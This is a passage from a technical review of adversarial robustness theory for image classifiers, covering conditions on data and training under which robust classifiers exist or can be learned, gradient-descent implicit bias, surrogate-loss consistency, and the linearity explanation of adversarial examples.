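In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask the reverse question of what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, keep all natural inputs at least 0.1 from its surface, allow ℓ2 changes of up to ε (with ε ≤ 0.1), and use the corrupted-instance risk.

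Their condition is that a class puts nearly all of its probability in a tiny volume. Formally, a class is (C, ε, δ)-concentrated if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of its probability and has volume at most C · exp(−nε). The name is confusing, because the impossibility proofs use a different property called concentration of measure. In a follow-up, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) renamed their property localisation. To show the difference, they consider inputs spread evenly over a cube with sides of length *a*. As *a* decreases, the inputs become more localised, but their concentration of measure does not change, because an attacker must still change the same number of coordinates to get from one half of the inputs to the other.

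Theorem 2.1 of the 2023 paper states that if some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ at radius ε, then at least one class is (C, ε, δ)-localised, where C is the volume of the region that gets this class's label. If all K classes are equally common, every class is localised, with Kδ in place of δ and the volume of the largest region as C. The proof has three steps:

1. The adversarial risk is an average over the classes, so at least one class k has a risk of at most δ.
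2. Let A be the region that the classifier labels k. An input from class k is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies inside A. The set S of such points therefore contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.
3. Surrounding every point of S with a ball of radius ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn-Minkowski inequality gives a lower limit on the volume of this larger set: its nth root is at least the nth root of S's volume plus the nth root of the small ball's volume. Since A itself fits inside a ball of radius 1, the volume of S can be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times that of A, which is less than exp(−nε) times that of A.

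With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the safe set takes up less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the region A. Nearly all high-dimensional data meets the condition this places on it, even though the condition sounds severe. Natural inputs that stay 0.1 from the surface all lie in a ball of radius 0.9, whose volume is 0.9ⁿ times that of the full ball. For ten equally common classes in 3,072 dimensions, that alone satisfies the condition. The theorem is correct, but under its own assumptions it rules out hardly any dataset with this many dimensions.

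### Why localisation is not sufficient

Pal and colleagues point out that localisation can't guarantee robustness, because all the classes may be localised on the same small set. If photographs of cats and dogs were distributed identically over the same small region, no classifier could tell them apart, even on unaltered images.

Localised classes can also lack a robust classifier even when they don't overlap. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the left half of the ball of radius 0.9 and the other over the right half. Both classes are localised, and a flat boundary separates them. But two safe inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point midway between them would need both labels. In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, the Brunn-Minkowski inequality then implies that, for any classifier, at least one of the halves has at most about one safe input in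 100 million. If the halves are equally common, every classifier has an adversarial risk of nearly 50% or more, so a classifier that always gives the same answer does about as well as any other.

### Separation is sufficient

The missing ingredient is distance between the classes. In Pal and colleagues' stronger condition, each class k has a set S_k with two properties:

- S_k contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.
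- At most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of any other class's set.

A classifier with an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ then exists, by their Theorem 3.1. It assigns the label k to any point within ε of S_k and not within ε of any other class's set, and it labels all other points arbitrarily. If x is in S_k and more than 2ε from all the other sets, any point the attacker can reach from x is within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so the classifier still labels it k.

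The gaps between the classes make them robust. The proof doesn't use the volume of the sets, and each class can be as large as the gaps allow. The 2024 paper extends the theorem to any distance, including the number of changed pixels.

Pal and colleagues illustrate the idea on the sphere. One class lies within an angle of 0.1 of a point P, with every angle from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. In high dimension, the sphere has almost no area near P, so making every angle equally likely requires an enormous density there. The density is infinite at P itself, so Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee.

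The natural classifier draws its boundary at the angle 0.1. An attacker with radius ε succeeds against the first class only when the input is within ε of that boundary, which happens with probability ε/0.1. At ε = 0.01, 10% of the first class is vulnerable. Hardly any of the second class is, since most points on a high-dimensional sphere are nearly at right angles to P. The overall risk is therefore about 5%. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can succeed against every input in the first class, and the risk reaches 50%.

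A variant shows more clearly how much depends on the data. Each class occupies half of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, one centred on P and the other on the opposite point, and every angle from a class's centre is equally likely. An attacker with ε = 0.1 then defeats 6.4% of inputs. If the inputs are instead spread evenly over each half, the same attacker defeats practically all of them. Only the distribution within each half differs between the two cases, since the boundary, the dimension and the radius are the same.

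A robust classifier can exist even when the classes intersect. In another of Pal and colleagues' examples, each class is a thin slab through the middle of a cube, and the slabs meet at right angles. An attacker can succeed only near the intersection, so the risk is at most about 2ε.

### The gap between the two conditions

The sufficient condition is not necessary. Pal and colleagues consider data with 95% dogs and 5% cats. By the usual definition, a classifier that always outputs "dog" has an adversarial risk of 5% at every radius, even if the cats lie among the dogs with no separation between the classes.

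When all K classes are equally common, this trick stops working, and separation becomes necessary too, though the permitted error changes. If a classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ, its risk on each class is at most Kδ. Let S_k be the inputs from class k on which the classifier is safe. Each S_k contains at least a fraction 1 − Kδ of its class, and, by the midpoint argument, these sets are more than 2ε apart. This is Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition with Kδ in place of both δ and γ. For ten classes and a risk of 1%, the condition holds with an error of 10% per class.

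What remains is the treatment of rare classes. The sufficient condition requires every class to have its own well-separated set, but a robust classifier may sacrifice a rare class entirely. Counting probability over all the data instead of class by class closes this gap:

A classifier with adversarial risk at most δ at radius ε exists if and only if one can assign each class a set of inputs, possibly empty, so that sets for different classes are more than 2ε apart and an input drawn from the data distribution lies in the set for its own class with probability at least 1 − δ.

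If such sets exist, a robust classifier can label everything within ε of each set with that set's class. Conversely, if a robust classifier exists, its safe inputs form such sets. In the example with dogs and cats, the dog set contains everything and the cat set is empty. Apart from technical questions about measurable sets, this condition is exact for the corrupted-instance definition, and it depends only on the data and the radius. But it is close to restating what robustness means, and it doesn't help anyone find the sets.

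The distance of 2ε can't be reduced. If two classes are tiny clusters 1.5ε apart, an attacker can move points from either one to the midpoint, so every classifier fails on one of them. This contradicts Pal and colleagues' suggestion that a cleverer construction might need a gap of only ε.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on adversarial risk when two classes are equally common. The bound comes from pairing as many inputs of one class as possible with inputs of the other that are at most 2ε away. Every classifier must fail on at least one input in each pair, so if a share m of each class can be paired, the adversarial risk is at least m/2. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves that this is exactly the lowest risk any classifier can achieve. Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one distribution to another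 as closely as possible, which here means pairing the most inputs.

They also work out the case of Gaussian classes, which are clouds of points that thin out from a centre. Suppose two round clouds have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart. A flat boundary halfway between them gives the lowest possible risk, which is 0.13% with no attack, 2.3% at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 16% at a radius of 2. These figures are the same in any number of dimensions.

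With three or more classes, comparing images in pairs is not enough. If three images from different classes are all within 2ε of each other, a classifier can be robust on only one of them. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) describes versions of optimal transport that handle many classes, and extends them to the losses used in training. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), researchers have proved that classifiers with the lowest possible adversarial risk exist, including for more than two classes.

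*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) offers a necessary and sufficient condition for robust classifiers to exist, but the condition applies to a given model rather than to the data, like those for linear classifiers and verified networks. It depends on how fast the model's loss can grow around a finite set of examples.

### Do real images meet the conditions?

The result of running the pairing calculation on a dataset applies only to the stored images, as Pal and colleagues note about their own calculation for the CIFAR-10 test set. A gap between 10,000 stored images does not show that the same gap separates all possible photographs of cats from those of dogs.

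Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* that Pal and colleagues' theorems do not identify the sets and that their parameters are hard to estimate. They instead pass images through a pretrained network and treat each class's outputs as a Gaussian cloud. The conditions then depend only on the clouds' centres and shapes, which can be estimated. They prove that the guarantee weakens gradually if the clouds are only roughly Gaussian. These conditions are easier to check, but they apply to the network's outputs, not to the images themselves.

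In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localisation directly on photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures to be classified by the program that made them. For each class, they found the directions in which its images vary and measured the volume of a box around them. If that volume is exp(−λn), the box is as large as an n-dimensional cube with sides of length exp(−λ). For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the equivalent side fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose with resolution in the other two datasets, reaching 2.27 for food and 2.70 for AI-generated pictures at 96 × 96.

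They conclude that real image classes are strongly localised and that Shafahi and colleagues' bound is therefore vacuous for these classes. Localisation is believable, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar, but the exact volumes are less trustworthy. An image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648 numbers, and the researchers had only a few hundred original photographs of each kind of seed or food. They expanded these to at least 30,000 images per class by adding flipped, rotated, cropped and filtered copies. With barely more images than dimensions, a box around the sample can be far too narrow in many directions. This problem gets worse at higher resolution, so it may explain part of the trend.

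Showing that the data are localised would establish only the necessary condition, which is very easy to meet. The researchers consider the separation between whole classes generally intractable to measure for real images, and they did not try.

They used attacks instead. They trained 192 networks, covering four designs, three defences plus no defence, four resolutions and the three datasets. For each network, they found the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts their figures for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions into a typical change. This is the square root of the mean squared change, in steps of the 0–255 brightness scale.

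| Dataset | Typical change, 64 × 64 | Typical change, 400 × 400 | Total ℓ2 change, 64 × 64 | Total ℓ2 change, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as dimension increases. This is true of the change per pixel, which is probably the better guide to what a person would notice. But the total ℓ2 change went up, because an image of 400 × 400 pixels has 39 times as many numbers as the smaller image in the comparison. Whether a claim about dimension holds therefore depends on which measure it uses.

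At 64 × 64, producing a particular wrong label took about 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change needed to produce any wrong label. At 400 × 400, the ratio fell to 2.3 for seeds and 2.6 for food, but rose to 3.9 for AI-generated pictures. The paper proves that the extra change needed should vanish in high dimension if the classes' densities stay bounded, but its measurements contradict that assumption.

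The researchers leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the growing vulnerability, but an averaging argument shows that the extra pixels do not by themselves force classifiers to be more vulnerable. One can shrink a 400 × 400 image to 64 × 64 by averaging and give it to the network for small images. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so this combined classifier is at least as robust per pixel as the small network, apart from small differences in how the images are resized. It also has the small network's lower accuracy. So there are classifiers for large images that are more robust than the ones the researchers trained.

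### Human vision as evidence

Like Garg and colleagues, Pal and colleagues treat human vision as a robust classifier of natural images. By Theorem 2.1, natural images must then be localised. Pal and colleagues also argue that the classes are separated, because a small change to a photograph of a dog does not produce a photograph of a cat.

The second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how people see. If no change of size ε alters the true label of a natural image, then natural images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the midpoint between two of them would have both labels. Truth proximity therefore implies the separation that Theorem 3.1 requires. Chowdhury and Urner's margin rate measures how often truth proximity fails when the Bayes optimal classifier supplies the labels.

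The evidence on how people perform is more mixed. Besides the experiments in which altered images misled people, Bartoldson and colleagues cite work showing that individual neurons in primates are susceptible to adversarial attack. Their estimate of human accuracy on attacked images does not put a limit on human adversarial risk, because the attacks targeted a network. Nobody can compute the gradients of a person's visual system to search for the worst image for that person.

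The argument also depends on parameters for the human classifier, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge are unknown. Their 2024 paper infers that ImageNet is localised from people's tolerance of a few altered pixels. Its theorem for localised data limits the volume to C · exp(−ε²/n), where ε is the number of altered values, n is the number of values in an input, and C is at least 1. For ImageNet, n is about 150,000, so tolerance of ten altered values gives a limit of 0.9993 · C. The whole cube has a volume of 1, so this limit barely restricts the volume. Tolerance of 1,000 altered values would give a limit of about 0.0013 · C.

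If people plainly see the same object in natural images after perturbations of a given radius, it is hard to believe that no classifier can be robust on such images at that radius. A classifier with a proof of robustness is better evidence against such an impossibility claim because it comes with a stated radius and error. An MNIST classifier has been proven robust on at least 87% of test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, so no theorem can show that every classifier has a corrupted-instance risk above 13% on those images at that radius.

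## Conditions on training for a robust classifier to be found

Even when the data allow a robust classifier, training can produce a vulnerable one. Nakkiran demonstrated this with a simple task. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (pixel values near 1) or all black (near −1). Random noise shifts each value by up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong.

A linear classifier that adds up the pixel values and checks the sign of the total gets the colour right even after ℓ∞ changes of almost 0.9. Nakkiran trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on 10,000 such images until its answers matched the stored labels for 99.9% of them. An ℓ∞ change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image.

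About 1,000 of the training images had wrong labels, and the network must have memorised nearly all of these to reach 99.9% training accuracy. It therefore had to give different answers to white images that differ by at most 0.2 at any pixel, so its output had to change steeply over short distances. The network had learned the correct boundary early on, and stopping after one epoch (one pass through the training images) gave a robust classifier. The later loss of robustness depends on both kinds of noise, because without wrong labels there would be nothing to memorise, and without pixel noise all white images would be identical, so no network could label some of them differently.

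No faint pattern in this task predicts the label, because every pixel robustly shows the colour and the noise is unrelated to it. A classifier can therefore be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran's non-transferring attack could not show this, because CIFAR-10 does contain such patterns. This conclusion holds only if "pattern" is defined by the data alone, since every task has non-robust features under the formula of Ilyas and colleagues. The experiment does not show how much memorised labels contribute to the vulnerability of networks trained on photographs.

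### Four possible explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known training methods produce vulnerable classifiers:

- **Existence:** No robust classifier exists.
- **Sample size:** Finding one takes too many training examples.
- **Computation:** A moderate number of examples contains enough information, but extracting it takes too long.
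- **Algorithm:** Researchers have not yet found the right training method.

Nakkiran's squares are an example of the last kind. A robust classifier exists and is easy to compute, and the same training method finds it if training stops early.

### Too few examples

Robustness can require many more training examples than accuracy does, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, each input consists of d numbers, and the two classes follow spherical Gaussian distributions centred on θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The standard deviation σ of the noise is a small constant times d^(1/4), so in high dimension the noise in any one coordinate is much larger than the signal.

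A single labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label, 1 or −1, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to ε, they prove two bounds:

- Averaging a constant times ε²√d examples gives an adversarial risk of at most 1%, for ε up to 1/4 (at very small ε, one example is enough).
- With fewer than another constant times ε²√d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected adversarial risk of almost 50% or more. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves 50%.

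The exact condition for linear classifiers explains the difference. Suppose d is 3,072, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 4. The weights learned from one example give an ordinary error rate of about 0.05%, but an attacker with ε = 0.5 can cause about 98% of inputs to be misclassified. Noise has raised the average size of the weights from 1 to 3.3, so the attacker can change the classifier's score more with the same ε. Averaging ten examples cancels much of this noise and reduces the adversarial risk to about 0.2%.

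The lower bound holds for any classifier. It assumes that θ is random, so a few examples give the learner only a rough estimate of it. Given those examples, new inputs from the two classes follow distributions centred on this estimate and on its negative. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can shift both distributions to the same centre, so no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. The same perturbation works against every learning algorithm, so it also transfers between classifiers.

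This is a limit on sample size, since a robust classifier exists and unlimited computing power would not help. The limit depends on the data. In a second model, every number is 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half of the time. One example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers still need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust at the radii they can withstand. But a classifier that first rounds every number to 1 or −1 undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar step helped networks learn robustly from fewer MNIST images, whose pixels are mostly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

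Their other experiments are consistent with the theory. An adversarially trained network fit the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but its accuracy under attack was only 47% on test images, compared with about 87% on unaltered ones. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off at a much smaller training set than accuracy under attack did. More data would probably help, but a gap between training and test accuracy does not prove that a lack of data is the only obstacle. The squares network had such a gap too, and stopping its training earlier was enough to make it robust.

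Bubeck and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the number of examples is usually the main obstacle. Suppose a task belongs to a known family, and a finite list of candidate classifiers includes a robust one for every task in that family. A learner can test every candidate under attack on the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of examples. For the Gaussian model, this takes on the order of d examples. They extend the result to data that a neural network could approximately generate, where the number of examples needed grows roughly with the network's number of weights times its number of layers.

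In such families, if a robust classifier exists, a moderate number of examples is enough to learn one. But there may be exponentially many candidates, so testing them all could take far too long.

### Too little computation

Bubeck and colleagues use the statistical query model to show that this delay can be unavoidable. In this model, an algorithm has access only to averages of chosen quantities over the data, accurate to within a set precision, and not to individual examples. Most standard learning methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model using gradients averaged over small batches of examples.

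They construct a task in which the two classes look the same in most directions. In a few hidden directions, the values of the two classes cluster at different points, but their means, variances and many higher moments are the same. Someone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly, but to anyone else the classes look almost identical. They then add one more number to each input, 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A classifier that reads this number is perfectly accurate, but an attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase the difference.

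On the order of d examples contain enough information to find a robust classifier. Yet a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that is robust at any radius above ρ, even if the answers are exponentially precise. The proof of this computational limit needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only statistical query algorithms, which exclude methods such as nearest-neighbour classification. Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for those methods too, but they can't prove it. The robust classifier is also only modestly robust, since its radius grows more slowly than √(log d), while the inputs have a length of about √d.

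Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result. One class consists of random bits, and the other of bits computed from a product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can tell the classes apart quickly, even after changes comparable in size to the inputs. Without the primes, no learner that runs in polynomial time does noticeably better than chance. This assumes that the quadratic residuosity problem is hard, meaning that nobody can efficiently recognise which numbers are squares modulo the product without knowing the primes. As in the earlier result, adding a number to each input that reveals its label makes ordinary accuracy easy to achieve.

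They add a case not covered by the list of four explanations, in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. Suppose a secure generator expands 500 random bits into 1,000 bits that look random. It has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs, and fewer than one in a billion random strings lies within 100 bit flips of any of them. A classifier that labels everything within 50 flips of an output "generated" is therefore almost perfectly robust to 50 flips. But no efficient program can compute this classifier's answers, or even do much better than chance at telling unaltered outputs from random strings.

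Garg and colleagues used cryptography to make a task hard for the attacker, whereas these constructions make a task hard for the learner. Both kinds of task are artificial. Bubeck and colleagues think the most important open question is whether a similar hardness result holds for natural data, and they note that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

### The bias of gradient descent

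Training can also miss a robust classifier that another method would find easily. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data equally well. The training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others is called its implicit bias.

Theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky describe the bias for a class of networks that includes those with two layers of parameters and ReLU units. They concern gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Suppose it reaches a low enough logistic or exponential loss to classify every training example correctly. If it then runs forever, the proportions between the parameters approach those of a solution to the first-order conditions of this problem:

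minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ is the list of all the network's parameters, N(xᵢ) is its output on example i, and yᵢ is the label, 1 or −1. Minimising the size of the weights in this way maximises the ℓ2 distance from the boundary to the nearest training example for a linear classifier, but not necessarily for a ReLU network.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider m training examples of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network exists for these examples. It has one unit per example that responds only near that example, and changing the network's output on any example takes an ℓ2 perturbation proportional to √d. If each class has at least a fixed share of the examples, gradient flow instead reaches a network for which a perturbation proportional to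 √(d/m) is enough to change the output. The same perturbation, added for one class and subtracted for the other, changes the classification of every training example, and making the network wider does not prevent this.

This theorem covers only attacks on training examples, and it requires fewer training examples than input dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions. Its data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. With enough examples to cover every cluster, gradient flow reaches a network that labels almost all new inputs correctly. A network exists that withstands ℓ2 changes of √d/8 on these data, but a perturbation proportional to √(d/k) flips the trained network's answer on almost every new input. The gap between these two sizes therefore matters when there are many clusters.

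Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with perpendicular centres of length 1. A linear classifier can add up an input's components along the centres of one class and subtract its components along the centres of the other. The score is then 1 or −1 at each centre. An attacker can move an input from a centre to the decision boundary by shifting it 0.01 along each of the 100 directions, which changes the score by 1. The ℓ2 size of this change is only √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. A classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands changes of up to about 0.71, half the distance between two centres.

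Frei and colleagues show that the trained ReLU networks are sensitive to all the clusters at once, much like this linear classifier. When the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same examples would be far more robust. The obstacle is therefore the training algorithm, rather than the existence of a robust classifier, the number of examples or the amount of computation. The result applies to networks with two layers of parameters that continue training indefinitely after fitting the training set.

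### Changing what gradient descent learns

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, follow training for a finite time and show that, for perpendicular clusters, each unit's weights come close to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres. Gradient descent therefore learns almost exactly the averages that make the classifier fragile. The proof assumes a fixed second layer and very small initial weights, and it requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰. Ignoring constant factors, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions. Their experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions shows the same behaviour, so the requirement probably comes from the method of proof.

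Training labels that name the cluster as well as the class can prevent this averaging, because gradient descent then learns each centre separately. Adding up the resulting probabilities within each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands ℓ2 changes proportional to √d. This robustness depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, because Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that fits the detailed labels almost perfectly, but gradient descent does not arrive at it.

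Li and colleagues tested this by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Networks trained with all ten labels resisted PGD better on the two-group task than networks trained only with the group labels. The same was true for telling odd from even digits on MNIST. But averaging over merged classes can't fully explain the vulnerability, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from all ten labels, and PGD at 8/255 still turns almost all of their correct answers into wrong ones.

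Changing the network can also change the bias. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with a polynomial version that raises its output to a power p and rescales it. In the example with 100 clusters, if each unit responds to one centre, an attacker's push of 0.01 towards another centre adds 0.01 to the score under an ordinary ReLU, but only 0.000001 when p is 3. They prove that such a classifier is robust almost up to the limit of 0.71 when p is at least 2 and the clusters are tight enough.

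That theorem concerns a classifier they constructed by hand. They conjectured that gradient flow finds this classifier when p is at least 3 and not too large, and finds the averaging classifier when p is 1. Li and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for p = 1. For the robust case, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a later paper, "Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs" (GMMs are mixtures of Gaussian clusters).

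Adversarial training changes the loss, which changes the bias. For linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the weights with the largest robust margin. An earlier proof required step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that gradient flow approaches the best possible robust classifier in a simplified model where only part of the last layer learns. Both results give sufficient conditions for special models.

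### When minimising the training loss minimises adversarial risk

Adversarial training could also fail because it minimises the wrong quantity. Adversarial risk counts errors, and a small change in the parameters usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ, a smoother penalty on the product of the network's score and the label, which is 1 or −1. A positive product means a correct answer. The attacker chooses the x' within the radius that makes the penalty largest.

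A surrogate is adversarially consistent for a task if driving the average penalty to its minimum always drives the adversarial risk to its minimum too. A convex loss is one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The usual convex losses, including the logistic loss, are consistent for every task when there is no attacker, but no convex loss is consistent for every task when there is one.

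The standard counterexample has two equally common classes, both spread evenly over a ball of radius ε, so either label is equally likely at every point. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an adversarial risk of 50%, the lowest possible. A network whose score is −1/n at the centre of the ball and 1/n everywhere else has an adversarial risk of 100% for every n, because the attacker can always cause an error by moving the input to the centre or away from it. But as n grows, the scores approach 0 and the average penalty approaches φ(0), the minimum for a convex loss on this task.

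In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) states an exact condition from Frank's own earlier work. It makes these assumptions:

- There are two labels, and adversarial risk means corrupted-instance risk.
- The loss φ is continuous, never increases as the score improves, and approaches 0 for very good scores.
- For coin-toss labels, no score has a lower average penalty than a score of 0. Every convex loss that meets the previous condition has this property.
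- The inputs have a probability density, so no single input or thin surface has positive probability.

Under these assumptions, φ is adversarially consistent for the task if and only if the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This means that for any two classifiers with the lowest adversarial risk, relabeling any of the inputs on which they disagree does not raise the risk. In the counterexample, the two constant classifiers, each of which gives one label to every input, both have the lowest risk, but some mixtures of them have a risk of 100%, so the condition fails.

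An equivalent test for consistency is whether, under some optimal attack, the inputs for which both labels are equally likely have probability zero. Suppose two equally common classes are distributed as bell curves on a line, with the same spread and centres at −1 and 1. An optimal attack with a radius below 1 moves the centres towards each other without making them meet. The labels are then equally likely only at the midpoint, which has probability zero, so the logistic loss is consistent. At a radius of 1, the centres meet, both labels are equally likely for every input, and consistency fails. In this example, consistency fails only at radii where no classifier does better than always giving the same answer.

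Some non-convex losses are consistent for every task. One example is a loss that equals 1 for scores of 0 or below and falls in a straight line to 0 at some positive score ρ. In the coin-toss example, a score near 0 gives an average loss of almost 1, while a firm answer gives 1/2, so minimising this loss rules out the bad sequence of networks.

The theorem limits the algorithm's choice of loss. It assumes unlimited data and allows any measurable function as a classifier, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent on a particular network will reach the minimum. If natural images lie on a thin manifold, they violate the theorem's assumption that the inputs have a density.

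Consistency concerns only the limit, which training never reaches. Frank therefore also bounds the excess adversarial risk, meaning the amount above its minimum, in terms of the excess average penalty under attack. If some classifier has zero adversarial risk, the excess risk is at most the excess penalty divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) is about 0.69, so an average penalty of 0.01 under attack guarantees an adversarial risk of at most 1.44%. This bound holds for convex losses too, and it applies whenever the classes are more than 2ε apart.

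The guarantee is weaker when some labels are noisy. If the more probable label still has a probability of at least 75% for every input after an optimal attack, the factor for the logistic loss rises from 1.44 to about 20. An excess penalty of 0.01 then guarantees only that the adversarial risk is within 20 percentage points of its minimum. Frank proves a more general bound that holds whenever the best robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This bound weakens as the attack brings the probabilities of more labels close to 50%, and in the example with two bell curves it fails completely at a radius of 1.

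## Testing whether a proposed cause is necessary or sufficient

The theorems about data and training state their assumptions, so one can check whether a case meets them. Most explanations of adversarial examples are looser. Someone names a property of neural networks, finds that it goes along with vulnerability, and calls it the cause. One can test such a claim as follows:

1. State the definition of an adversarial example, the radius, and the classifiers that the claim covers. Define the cause so that one can measure it separately from vulnerability.
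2. Look for adversarial examples where the cause is absent, to refute the claim that it is necessary.
3. Look for classifiers that have the cause but no adversarial examples, to refute the claim that it is sufficient.
4. Change the cause, keep everything else as fixed as possible, and see whether vulnerability changes.
5. Treat a correlation between the cause and vulnerability as weaker evidence than any of these.

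A search for counterexamples can refute a claim that a cause is necessary or sufficient, but only a proof can establish one, because some classifiers will always be untested. Changing the proposed cause directly can show that it contributes to vulnerability. Correlations are weak evidence, mainly because adversarial training changes a network's weights, decision boundary and internal features all at once. If the networks being compared had different amounts of adversarial training, all of these properties may correlate with robustness, whichever of them is responsible.

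Papers on adversarial examples often call a property "sufficient" if it can produce adversarial examples without the other proposed causes. In this weak sense, a short circuit is sufficient for a fire because it can start one without an arsonist, even though most short circuits start no fire. A single case can establish this kind of sufficiency. It shows that the other proposed causes are not necessary, but not that every classifier with the property is vulnerable. The verdicts below use the strict sense, in which a sufficient condition guarantees adversarial examples.

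### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε can shift its score by εmn. The shift grows with n even though each change stays the same size. They also argued that common neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness, because designers chose nearly linear units to make the networks easy to train.

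"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that linear behavior is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, mainly because the one-step gradient sign attack succeeds while treating the network as linear. The attack caused 99.9% error in a simple linear classifier on MNIST at ε = 0.25, and 87.15% error in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1. This shows that the loss often keeps rising in the attack's direction far enough to cause a mistake. But projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient over several steps, works better. This suggests that the loss also curves.

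Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised three objections to the linear explanation. They found its formal argument unconvincing because the score of an ordinary input can also grow in proportion to n, the number of input dimensions. There are also classes of images on which linear classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial examples. Finally, the adversarial examples for a linear classifier of 3s and 7s look very different from those for GoogLeNet.

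The earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs illustrates the first two objections. Once every input was shifted by 0.1 in favour of the correct class, an attacker with a radius of 8/255 could hardly ever flip the label. With four times as many inputs, the typical score and the largest change the attacker could make to it would both be four times as large, so the attacker would still rarely succeed. Linearity in high dimension is therefore not sufficient, in the strict sense, for adversarial examples.

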